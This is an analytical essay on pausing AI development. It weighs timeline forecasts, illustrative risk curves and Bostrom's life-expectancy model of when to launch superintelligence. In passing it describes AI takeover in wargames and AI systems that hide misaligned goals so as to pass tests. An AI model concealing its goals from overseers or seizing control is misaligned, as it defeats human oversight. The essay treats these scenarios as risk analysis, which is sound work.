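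The rows are also only partly comparable because they forecast different milestones. An AI could conceivably be transformative in Ord's sense without matching top experts at nearly everything. The November forecast itself covers more than one milestone, and its most confident claim is about the superhuman AI researcher. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that METR's findings convinced him that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress would then speed up until it reaches superintelligence. Even with plentiful AI labor, research could still run short of computing power for experiments.

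The length of the later stages is very uncertain. In August, Brendan Halstead adjusted the AI Futures Project's model of the time between automated coding and top-expert-dominating AI. He imposed a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, and he drew the maximum at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. A short ban on top-expert-dominating AI would gain less the longer those stages last.

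Some forecasts don't specify a milestone. The last of the nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, is "AGI 2027". As Lee points out, the prediction doesn't define AGI, so it will be hard to score a year from now. The missing definition also makes it impossible to calculate from this forecast how much delay a pause would buy.

Regulation causes a different error, because the formula requires dates that assume no pause. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, which is close to that condition. Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive in the world as it is, so some of his late dates may reflect government intervention. The same could be true of the expert panel's dates, since its members also answered a question about what might enable or block AGI.

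Suppose, purely for illustration, that Ord's distribution includes a 25 percent chance that governments block transformative AI for the next ten years, regardless of how close it is. His published chances of it arriving by each date in that period would then be three quarters of what they would be without a pause. Correcting for this raises the expected delay of a ten-year ban from 2.0 to 2.6 years. Forecasts that include regulation therefore always understate the delay a ban would cause.

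### How news changes the answer

On November 22, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and many people read the figures as a sign that AI was speeding up. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers progress at this kind of prediction central to understanding how AI advances.

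Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper fitted two straight lines to the record, which covers 13 models since GPT-3.5 tested on OpenAI's own code. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by about 0.156 a year, or seven times as fast.

A sevenfold change in the loss trend need not mean a sevenfold change in the pace of AI, so it would be a mistake to divide Ord's median wait of twelve years by seven and get less than two. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks and receive rewards for good results, and which produced much of the progress before 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost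 three years apart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 was much more capable, scoring 149 on a capability index compared with 127 for GPT-4o.

Broader measures support this caution. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers were trying to explain in December why OpenAI's loss had broken its trend when two general capability indexes had not. They tentatively suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output.

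The steep part of the record may also be temporary. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then put its accumulated research and spare computing power to use all at once. If so, the loss fell quickly because the company was catching up, and the fall should slow when the backlog runs out. gw does not claim to know that this is true, only that any other explanation has to be better. Ord worries that the curve's shape could come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that the test set was small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into units during the period.

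The record of pretraining loss is still evidence about when advanced AI will arrive. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, explains that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pretraining had contributed little to progress at OpenAI for years, but it is now contributing again, on top of reinforcement learning, which makes early dates somewhat more likely. But nobody knows what loss would correspond to advanced AI, so the record alone is not enough to forecast a date.

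If someone who held Ord's distribution reacted strongly to the news and halved every date in it, the median would move from twelve years away to six. A five-year ban would then gain 1.0 years instead of 0.45, and a ten-year ban would gain 3.5 instead of 2.0. The halving is hypothetical, but any news that brings every date forward by the same proportion raises the value of short bans by a larger factor than that of long ones.

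News can also move a forecaster's median a long way without changing the expected delay from a short ban. If Ord moved his median from 2038 to 2033 but still saw a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, the expected delay from a five-year ban would stay at 0.45 years, while the expected delay from a ten-year ban would rise from 2.0 to 2.7 years.

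## Is extra time worth more when advanced AI is close?

A year of delay is worth more if it removes more danger, and that may depend on how soon advanced AI would otherwise have arrived. To work this out we need a risk curve, R(t), which gives the probability that advanced AI causes an irreversible catastrophe if it arrives t years from now. In each scenario, the benefit of a pause is the risk at the no-pause arrival date minus the risk at the delayed date:

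risk avoided = R(T) − R(delayed date)

Nobody has measured such a curve. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would carry a 40 percent risk if it arrived today, and that each year of preparation removes about a tenth of the remaining risk, so that R(t) = 40% × e^(−0.1t). This curve flattens over time, so a one-year delay lowers the risk by 3.1 percentage points if advanced AI is 2 years away, 2.1 points if it is 6 years away, and 0.8 points if it is 15 years away.

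The table compares two policies with the same expected delay, 3.6 years. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

| No-pause arrival date | Probability | Risk without a pause | Points avoided, ten-year moratorium | Points avoided, 3.6-year freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.3 | 32.7% | 18.0 | 9.9 |
| 6 years | 0.3 | 22.0% | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 15 years | 0.4 | 8.9% | 0 | 2.7 |
| Expected | | 20.0% | 7.6 | 6.0 |

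The moratorium lowers the expected risk by 7.6 percentage points, from 20.0 to 12.4 percent. The 2-year scenario contributes 5.4 of those points, about 70 percent of the total, although its probability is only 0.3.

The freeze reduces risk less because part of its delay falls in the 15-year scenario, where the risk is already low and delay is worth least. That scenario accounts for 1.4 of the freeze's 3.6 expected years, while the moratorium gains all of its time in the two earlier scenarios. The gap would be wider if long delays didn't have diminishing returns. In the 2-year scenario, the moratorium's eight years remove an average of 2.3 points of risk each, while the freeze's 3.6 years remove 2.8 points each. A freeze that lasted the full ten years would avoid 12.6 points.

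Counting risk instead of years also changes the case for long bans. The later years of a ban gain the most delay, but by then a year removes less risk. For a fixed-end moratorium, the expected risk avoided is

∫₀ᴸ F(t) × (−R′(t)) dt

where −R′(t) is the rate at which the risk is falling. On the illustrative numbers, the third year of a ban avoids 0.9 points, the seventh 1.3, the tenth 0.9 and the fifteenth 0.6. Extending a ban from five years to fifteen multiplies the expected delay by more than seven but the risk avoided by only a little over four, from 2.5 points to 11.1.

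If we use real forecasts in the same formula and keep the invented risk curve, a ten-year ban reduces risk by 4.1 points on Ord's distribution and 9.7 points on Kokotajlo's from early 2026. Both reductions are slightly more than 2 points per expected year of delay, so they differ almost entirely because Ord and Kokotajlo disagree about dates, which changes how much delay to expect from the ban.

### Does the risk really flatten out?

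The advantage of early scenarios depends on the shape of the curve. McAleese's rough guess of one percentage point a year gives a straight line, so a year of delay is worth the same whenever it comes, and the moratorium and the freeze both avoid 3.6 points.

The curve could also start flat. Suppose that risk stays at 40 percent for twelve years while researchers do foundational work, then falls by 5 points a year for six years. In the illustrative example, the ten-year moratorium would avoid no risk, because it ends before the research starts to reduce risk. The 3.6-year freeze would still avoid 6.0 points, all of them in the 15-year scenario.

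*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to expect flattening. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten, Cotton-Barratt expects the chance of solving it to rise roughly with the logarithm of the total work done, so each doubling of that total adds about the same chance. If researchers do the same amount of work each year, the second year doubles the total, but the sixteenth adds only a fifteenth to it.

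If the field keeps growing exponentially, however, the same logarithm gives a straight line. In a field that has always grown by 20 percent a year, one more year makes the total 1.2 times as large, whether it comes early or late. Such growth is plausible. The effective altruism movement, which has supplied much of the money and many of the people for AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, according to *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. The case for a flattening curve therefore depends partly on this growth slowing down.

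### Where one more researcher helps most

People who work on AI safety have argued for more than a decade about the related question of which arrival dates to prepare for. They use "leverage" to mean how much good a given effort does if a particular date turns out to be right. Much of the reasoning also applies to a pause, although a pause adds years rather than researchers.

Cotton-Barratt compared safety work for AI that comes within 20 years with work for AI that comes 20 to 70 years out. He saw two advantages in the early case: people can foresee better what will be useful, and less work will have accumulated by the deadline, so each addition counts for more. His first model multiplies three ratios of early to late. Using median guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, it gives

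0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

The first factor means that early AI seemed about a fifth as likely as late AI. The second means that work done now would be 1.5 times as well suited to the early problem, and the third that the late problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying the three factors makes the estimated value of an extra unit of work on the early problem about three times as high as on the late one.

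In Cotton-Barratt's second model, work today can attract more people later. If the field grows exponentially, a 1 percent boost today is still a 1 percent boost decades from now, so the early problem loses its advantage of having received less work by the deadline. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has received so far, and his colleagues guessed that the late problem had received three times as much. This makes early work 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as late work, so late work is about 1.5 times as valuable as early work. He built the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them.

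The inputs were guesses by five to eight people and varied widely. Estimates of how much more work the late problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times, and the lowest would reverse the first result. The probabilities are also out of date, because forecasters have since moved much more probability into Cotton-Barratt's early window, which closes in 2035. If the two windows were equally likely and nothing else had changed, the first model would give 15 and the second 3, both favoring early work.

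He also suspected that people neglect early scenarios for a less respectable reason, the fear of embarrassment. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for an unlikely early arrival will probably look foolish afterwards, even if preparing was sensible. Legislators who vote for a ban that expires before anyone could have broken it run the same risk.

Ord thought in 2026 that governments and universities should do more to prepare for early arrival, but that specialists already focus heavily on it and may be neglecting slower projects. Some who replied to him thought the specialists were right. They argued that an early arrival is easier to plan for, because the world would be much like today's, and that it would be more dangerous, which leaves more risk to remove. They added that work done for an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, more so than work done for a late arrival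 does if AI comes early.

The last argument is good advice for a researcher choosing a project, but it doesn't apply to a moratorium that ends too early. The argument from danger is also limited, because a little more time can't always reduce a high risk. If making AI safe takes decades of work and AI is three months away, a fourth month will hardly reduce the risk.

### Forethought's case for the middle dates

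Forethought compared three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research, a narrower milestone than advanced AI: the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045. It set aside how likely each date is and asked only how much good an effort would do if that date were correct. For work against AI takeover (AI systems seizing control from people), it multiplied two quantities:

impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if AI does not take over

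Most earlier discussion focused on the first quantity. The second can vary just as much, because avoiding a takeover is worth less if a dictator or a war ruins the future anyway.

To estimate the second quantity, two contributors each guessed four probabilities for each date. Assuming no takeover, these were the chances that the world would avoid, in turn, an extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes such as war and engineered pandemics, rule by people with bad values, and a failure to work out what is worth pursuing. One contributor's figures for 2027 were 76, 97, 57 and 50 percent, which multiply to 21 percent. For 2035 they were 80, 96, 65 and 55 percent, which multiply to 27 percent.

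Forethought combined both contributors' guesses and concluded that the future is worth 30 to 50 percent more if AI research is automated in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. It valued a future with automation in 2035 at 55 to 90 percent more than one with automation in 2045, mainly because it expects authoritarian countries, especially China, to have more influence by 2045. The 90 percent figure looks too high, because the first contributor's figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note. Using 0.16 would lower it to about 75 percent.

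Given these values, early work is the better choice only if it removes 30 to 50 percent more risk than the same effort would in the 2035 scenario. Forethought judged that experienced researchers who can start at once probably meet this condition, but that donors probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. It concluded that work against takeover has the most leverage if AI research is automated in roughly 2 to 10 years, with direct work best near the short end of that range and money near the long end. Efforts to improve a future without takeover do the most good if there are more than ten years left, since humanity is then more likely to survive to benefit from them.

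On the illustrative risk curve, a year of delay removes 2.2 times as much risk at the end of 2027 as at the end of 2035. This is well above the threshold, so Forethought's estimates would reduce the advantage of early scenarios but not eliminate it. However, the contributors describe some of their inputs as "illegible guesses", and the ranking of 2035 above 2045 depends largely on one geopolitical judgment. A reader who cares only about preventing extinction can ignore that ranking and consider only how much risk a year of delay removes.

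### Arriving late and being held back

Forethought expects takeover risk to be lower at later dates, but some of its reasons would not apply to a pause. If AI comes late because each improvement is difficult, progress will probably stay slow after AI automates research, giving governments time to react. A pause that delays easily built AI until the same date gives people more years to prepare, but it doesn't make later improvements harder.

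The calculation at the start of this section leaves out this difference, because it assigns the same risk to a given date regardless of how the world reached it. Suppose that in the illustrative example, AI delayed by a ban until year ten carries a risk of 20 percent, rather than the 14.7 percent given by the curve. The ten-year moratorium then lowers the expected risk by 4.4 percentage points instead of 7.6, and the 2-year scenario now accounts for nearly 90 percent of the benefit.

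Tom Davidson, quoted in the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, has a more serious worry. He argues that if a slowdown agreement collapses after years of building chips, the race that follows could be much faster and more dangerous than if there had been no agreement. The reviewer doubts that speed is a major cause of the risk, and expects the risk to depend more on how well people understand AI safety when the race begins. That understanding should improve every year. Both effects could be real, and which is larger depends on how much safety research people complete before the agreement fails.

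A delay could also make AI more dangerous, even without a race. Today's models learn from human writing, and Forethought suggests this may make it unusually easy to train them to act on human values. If AI comes soon, developers will probably build it this way, but after a long pause they might use a method that is harder to make safe. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project raises stranger possibilities for a decades-long ban, such as genetically enhanced researchers racing to superintelligence even faster than ordinary ones would have.

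### What people would have to do with the time

Critics of pausing point to the years before 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose AI systems to study. Much of their work was theoretical, and little of it helped make later systems safe. This is fair evidence that extra time alone does little, but it is weaker evidence against a pause today, because researchers could now experiment on very capable models if the rules allowed it.

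Role-playing exercises at the AI Futures Project show how the rules of a slowdown could keep the extra time from being useful. Kokotajlo described them in July 2026 in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. In about ten of the group's roughly one hundred exercises, the United States and China began with an informal agreement to slow down, and these went much better on average. But in one recent game, the players only cut the computing power available for AI development and had no way to see what companies were using it for. Few people could then work with the AI systems, and the systems couldn't do safety research themselves. After a couple of years, the world was hardly better prepared. A new administration lifted the limits, companies rushed to superintelligence, and the AIs took over. Kokotajlo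 thought something similar had happened about twice.

A handful of games, designed by people who favor a particular plan, show a believable way to waste a pause, but we can't infer from them how often real pauses would fail. Simple arithmetic supports the same worry, because it suggests that how people manage a pause can matter more than its length. Suppose a company would spend three months at the most dangerous stage, with a tenth of its researchers working on safety. A pause that stretched this to fifteen months would allow five times as much safety work. Having half of the researchers work on safety would achieve the same without a pause, and doing both would allow twenty-five times as much.

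Extra researchers can't completely replace time, because some work has to happen in sequence. Kokotajlo expects that developers will have to stop several times to reassess and perhaps restart a training run with a different design. Developers also lack quick feedback on the failures that matter most. A capable AI with the wrong goals might notice that they were wrong and hide them until it no longer needed to, so passing a test would be weak evidence that an AI's goals were right.

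For these reasons he thinks three months is far too little time to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend. He suspects that even a decade would be too short if only humans did the research. With a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than people, he thinks a few years could plausibly be enough. This implies that the risk stays high until AI systems are capable and trustworthy enough to help with the research, and then drops steeply.

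On this view, most of the benefit of extra time comes from making it safe to hand research over to AI. For a company that can slow down only briefly, *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* recommends accepting some risk of losing control at earlier stages to leave more time for making the handover safe. The roadmap acknowledges that this is risky advice if the methods for controlling the earlier systems turn out to be weak.

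### How much risk could a pause remove?

The published estimates are personal judgments. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) ranked five situations by how much political will there is to deal with the danger. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the American government secures one to three years, and in Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E, where there is the least political will.

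If the ten years accounted for the whole difference, the risk would halve about every three years, compared with every seven on the illustrative curve. But a world that agrees on Plan A also has more careful companies and spends far more on safety, and some of that would lower the risk even without a pause. The 68-point gap is therefore better read as an estimate of how much extra time and serious effort could together reduce the risk.

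Kokotajlo's figures have the same problem. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent if governments adopt his group's ten-year plan, which also requires companies to publish their research. If the current race continues, he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI. If the two outcomes are comparable, the plan lowers the risk by at least 35 percentage points. McAleese's 2022 estimate, which isolates the effect of another year of research, implies a reduction of about 10 points over ten years. On the illustrative curve, a ten-year delay lowers the risk by 21 points when advanced AI is two years away.

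Much of this spread comes from disagreement about how hard alignment is. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that at least half of the criticism it receives will come from people who think alignment is either much harder or much easier than the plan assumes. Both groups have reason to value a pause less. If alignment is easy, extra time can't reduce the risk much because there is little to begin with. If it is hard enough, most of the risk will remain even after ten years. A pause of a few years helps most if alignment is too hard to solve in a rush but can be solved with that much more time.

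*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* says that people who doubt AI could ever escape human control will consider costly efforts to prevent this as silly as the worry itself. If the illustrative curve started at 4 percent instead of 40, the ten-year moratorium would avoid less than 0.8 points of expected risk, though about 70 percent of that reduction would still come from the 2-year scenario.

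## What does waiting cost the people alive today?

A pause that lowers the risk from advanced AI also postpones whatever good advanced AI could do, and some people will die before it comes. Bostrom has built the most detailed model of this loss. He counts only the interests of people who already exist (a person-affecting view) and compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Waiting for a better surgeon can be sensible, but the patient may die in the meantime.

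### Forty years against fourteen hundred

The model starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, Bostrom assumes, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If an immediate launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

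(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

Many people have criticized the 97 percent figure, some of them for a claim Bostrom does not make. He told one critic that it could be "highly misleading" to say the model shows that such a risk is acceptable. It shows only that life expectancy would rise. At a risk of 96 percent, everyone would almost certainly die at once, and the average would rise only because of a small chance of extremely long lives. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, and leaves out the option of launching later, which may be better still, just as a patient who prefers surgery today to no surgery may do better to have it next year.

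### When to stop waiting

The second version of the model adds that option. Let m0 be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, and m1 the yearly chance after a successful launch, 1/1,400. If the launch comes after t years and carries a risk R(t) of killing everyone, then

life expectancy = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − R(t)) / m1

The first term is how long a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the person's chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years.

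To find the best date, consider waiting one more year. The person gains a year of ordinary life. They also have a chance m0 of dying during that year and so losing their chance, 1 − R, of living another 1,400 years. If they survive, the launch is safer than it would have been. Adding up these effects and dividing by 1,400 years gives a stopping rule. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

yearly fall in risk > m0 × (1 − R) − m1

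At a risk of 20 percent, the right-hand side is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or about 1.9 percentage points. If another year of safety work would lower the risk by more than that, people alive today gain from waiting. The required reduction is smaller when the risk is higher, because someone who dies while waiting has lost a smaller chance of a long life. At a risk of 50 percent, it is 1.2 points a year.

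The illustrative risk curve starts at 40 percent and falls by about a tenth of its value each year. Under the rule, the best time to launch is about seven years from now, when the risk is 19 percent. If companies could build advanced AI in two years, they should therefore wait another five before launching it. If building it took six years, they should wait a little over one, and if it took fifteen, they should launch as soon as it is built.

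### Do one in forty people die each year?

For simplicity, Bostrom assumes a constant yearly death rate of 1 in 40. This gives a realistic average of 40 remaining years of life, but it implies that about 205 million of the world's 8.2 billion people will die in the next twelve months. At 170,000 deaths a day, the real number is about 62 million, or 0.76 percent. Most people are not old, so most of the deaths that make up the 40-year average are still decades away. The constant rate moves many of them into the next few years, so it overstates how many people would die during even a short delay.

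The stopping rule uses only the death rate at the time, so it is easy to correct. With a death rate of 0.76 percent instead of 2.5 percent, the hurdle at a 20 percent risk drops from 1.9 percentage points a year to about 0.5.

The choice of death rate can reverse the model's conclusion. McAleese roughly guessed that the risk of existential catastrophe was 50 percent and that each year of research would lower it by one percentage point. If by "existential catastrophe" he means that everyone dies, that reduction is too small to justify waiting at Bostrom's death rate, which requires 1.2 points a year. It is large enough at the real death rate, which requires only 0.3 points.

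Optimal delays change just as much. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the optimal delay in Bostrom's model is 8 months. Using today's death rate instead gives about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. If it had reached 1 percent by then, the optimal delay would be a little under nine years.

The table shows how a ten-year moratorium changes life expectancy in the running example, where every arrival date, probability and risk is illustrative.

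| No-pause arrival date | Probability | Change in life expectancy, 1 in 40 dying each year | Change at today's death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.3 | +41 years | +187 years |
| 6 years | 0.3 | −7 years | +66 years |
| 15 years | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected | | +10 years | +76 years |

If AI was very close, the moratorium helps people alive today at either death rate. In the 6-year scenario, waiting four more years is clearly worth it at today's death rate, but at Bostrom's rate the additional deaths outweigh the added safety. The last column is slightly too favorable to waiting because it ignores aging. However, a death rate of 1 percent throughout, which probably more than allows for aging, still gives an expected gain of 66 years.

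### Whose life is at stake

The average also hides a conflict between people's interests. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has roughly the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so waiting another year is worthwhile for that person even if the risk is not falling. For someone with a 5 percent chance of dying within the year, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk, starting from 20 percent, falls by at least 3.9 percentage points a year.

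Bostrom therefore expects people who are old, sick or poor to prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of social welfare recommend, the best launch date moves earlier. One view he considers, which he calls the "full cup", would move it later. It holds that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond that age adds little, so the young have much to lose from a risky launch and the old have little to gain.

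Bostrom argues that extra years seem unappealing in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it doesn't show how much they would risk for another thousand years, or whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives too. Bostrom thinks concern for family roughly cancels out, because the young also want their parents and grandparents to live long enough to be cured.

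The model also assumes that everyone who survives the launch gets the long life. Several commenters doubted this, and one asked what would happen if only billionaires did. Suppose one survivor in ten lives another 1,400 years and the rest live another 40, for an average of 176 years. The risk threshold for launching now rather than never falls only to 77 percent, but the case for hurrying almost disappears. At today's death rate and a 20 percent risk, waiting would be justified if the risk fell by 0.04 percentage points a year.

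### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom tests his result by changing his assumptions about what people value. The table shows the best delay if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above, and all rows use the death rate he assumes, 1 in 40.

| What people value | Initial risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
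| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years count 3% less per year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years matter less in a long life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favors delay because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future, while the danger of dying at the launch is immediate. In the stopping rule, discounting lowers the hurdle by the discount rate times the risk. A 3 percent discount rate and a 20 percent risk lower Bostrom's hurdle by 0.6 points, from 1.9 to 1.3. At today's death rate, the hurdle would drop just below zero, and any progress would justify waiting.

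The prospect of a better life after the launch favors launching sooner, since each year of waiting is spent in the worse condition. This effect is limited because people have to survive the launch to enjoy that life, however good it would be. With a 3 percent discount rate and risk falling by a tenth a year, an immediate launch is never optimal in the model if the risk is above 34 percent.

In the last row, Bostrom uses estimates from health economics to model a common kind of caution. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Even so, the risk is still between 18 and 21 percent when the delays in that row end. A reader who finds a one-in-five chance of everyone dying intolerable disagrees with something more basic in the model than its discount rate.

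The speed of safety progress affects the best delay more than most of these adjustments do, and the delay is longest when progress is slow but steady. If safety work halves the risk every year, the best delay from a 50 percent starting risk is 3.9 years, with or without discounting. If it removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, the best choice without discounting is to launch at once, because waiting achieves too little. With a 3 percent discount rate, the best delay is 29 years.

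The exact launch date also matters less than it seems, because life expectancy changes slowly on either side of the best one. One commenter reran the model with a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, and found that people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy could wait 11 years instead of the optimal 8 months. The longer wait would lower their life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch from about 19 percent to about 6.

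### Objections to the model

Bostrom notes that his risk figure can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. A critic responded that if 1,400-year lives justify a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, they also justify killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live that long. The two options have the same value in the simple model, yet almost everyone would find the second monstrous. The critic added that the first is arguably worse, because it would probably leave nobody to carry on.

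Bostrom answered that there may be a moral difference between killing people and allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match. He also pointed out that the second deal treats people very unequally, since a few live for centuries and the rest die, whereas in the first everyone shares the same fate. Both replies are reasonable, but in making them he concedes that life expectancy alone can't settle whether a launch is right. The critic's point also applies to the later versions, where the chosen launch still carries a risk of about 20 percent. It is a weaker objection to the stopping rule as a measure of what people lose by waiting, because someone who thinks that no one may gamble with other people's lives can accept the estimate of that loss and still oppose the launch.

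Consent raises a similar difficulty for the comparison with surgery. A patient decides whether to have an operation, but a few companies or governments would decide for everyone whether to launch advanced AI. Bostrom replied that one can work out the consequences for people's interests without settling who ought to choose. That is true, but the comparison is still weaker than it first appears.

Safety work lowers the risk over time, which answers another objection, that the model would postpone the launch forever. Suppose the model gives a wait of three years. A year later, the people then alive still have about 40 years left on average, which might seem to justify another three-year wait. But the risk is lower after a year of safety work, so the model now gives two years, then one, then none.

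The objection succeeds if the risk stops falling and the planners keep expecting progress to resume, because they would then decide every year to keep waiting. They can avoid this by applying the stopping rule to the progress they observe, not the progress they expect. Bostrom also raises a political version of the objection. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, waiting a few decades will always suit them, and by the time those decades have passed, a new group with the same interests will have replaced them.

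The objection that changes the numbers most is about medicine. Bostrom's comparison assumes that without superintelligence, people would keep dying at about today's rate. If other research slowed aging, that rate, m0, would fall, and fewer people would die while waiting. At a risk of 20 percent, halving today's death rate would lower the hurdle from 0.5 points a year to about 0.2. Bostrom agrees that the effect could be large. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of dying than they now face in 10 years of waiting.

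One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely a longevity breakthrough is, even though he models the pace of safety research in great detail. The complaint is fair, because in his main tables he in effect assumes there won't be one. In reply, Bostrom gave no probability but said that progress on longevity had been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He also thought there was a reasonable chance that existing methods of freezing the dead preserve them well enough for later revival, but hardly anyone signs up. His caution about medicine seems right for a delay of a few years, since new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. Ignoring such treatments is much harder to defend for a delay of several decades.

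### Waiting for wealth

Waiting would also delay higher incomes. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause human extinction. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary for non-economists, explains that in the simplest version of the model, the society should stop when the value of a year of life, divided by a person's annual consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, that means stopping when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. In the United States it is now worth about six. As people grow richer, more consumption adds less to their lives and survival matters more, and how long to run the AI depends heavily on how quickly this happens. If each doubling of income always adds the same satisfaction, the society should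 run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If satisfaction instead levels off toward a ceiling, on one standard assumption it should stop after four and a half years, with a risk of about 4 percent.

In Jones's framework, a much higher risk is acceptable if AI also lowers death rates, because longer lives offset the risk of death directly, which extra income does not. The case for haste in both models therefore rests on the medical advances AI might bring. Houlden weakens that case by adding ordinary growth of 2 percent a year without the AI, then tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The effect of the pause ranges from lowering the value of the future by about 0.4 percent to raising it by 3.3 percent, depending on the discount rate and how quickly satisfaction levels off as income rises.

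### Is a ban harmless if advanced AI is far off?

A ban on something nobody can build yet may still make people wait, depending on what else it forbids, though a common reassurance is that such a ban does no harm because it keeps no one waiting.

A narrow ban forbids only building advanced AI, while a broad ban also keeps weaker systems from being built or sold, including ones that would have helped doctors, engineers and office workers. People lose those benefits every year a broad ban lasts, whether or not advanced AI was close. They may also pay for inspectors and paperwork, and Bostrom lists a recession among the possible side effects of a pause.

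Let G be the average net value of a year of delay, after subtracting the deaths and other losses it causes, and let K be the cost of keeping a broad ban in force for a year. A ban of L years is worthwhile if

G × expected delay > K × L

In the illustrative example, a ten-year ban that lets preparation continue has an expected delay of 3.6 years. If the ban is broad, it is worthwhile only if each year of delay does more than about 2.8 times (10 / 3.6) as much good as each year of the ban does harm. A narrow ban does close to no harm, so almost any benefit from delay is enough to justify it.

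The further away advanced AI is, the more a year gained by a ban must be worth relative to the loss from a year of the ban. For a ten-year ban, the required ratio is about 2.2 on Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 and 5 on Ord's. The ratio is highest for short bans, at about 30 for a two-year broad ban on Ord's forecast.

A broad ban might also slow the preparatory work, which would gain more time. With a carry-over share of 0.5, the expected delay in the example is 5.9 years and the ratio falls to 1.7. If the ban stopped all progress, it would work as a freeze and the ratio would be 1. But in the 15-year scenario, a ten-year freeze lowers the illustrative risk by less than 6 points and makes everyone wait ten more years for better medicine. With Bostrom's death rate, it shortens life expectancy by about 145 years. Realistic death rates would reduce this loss but not eliminate it.

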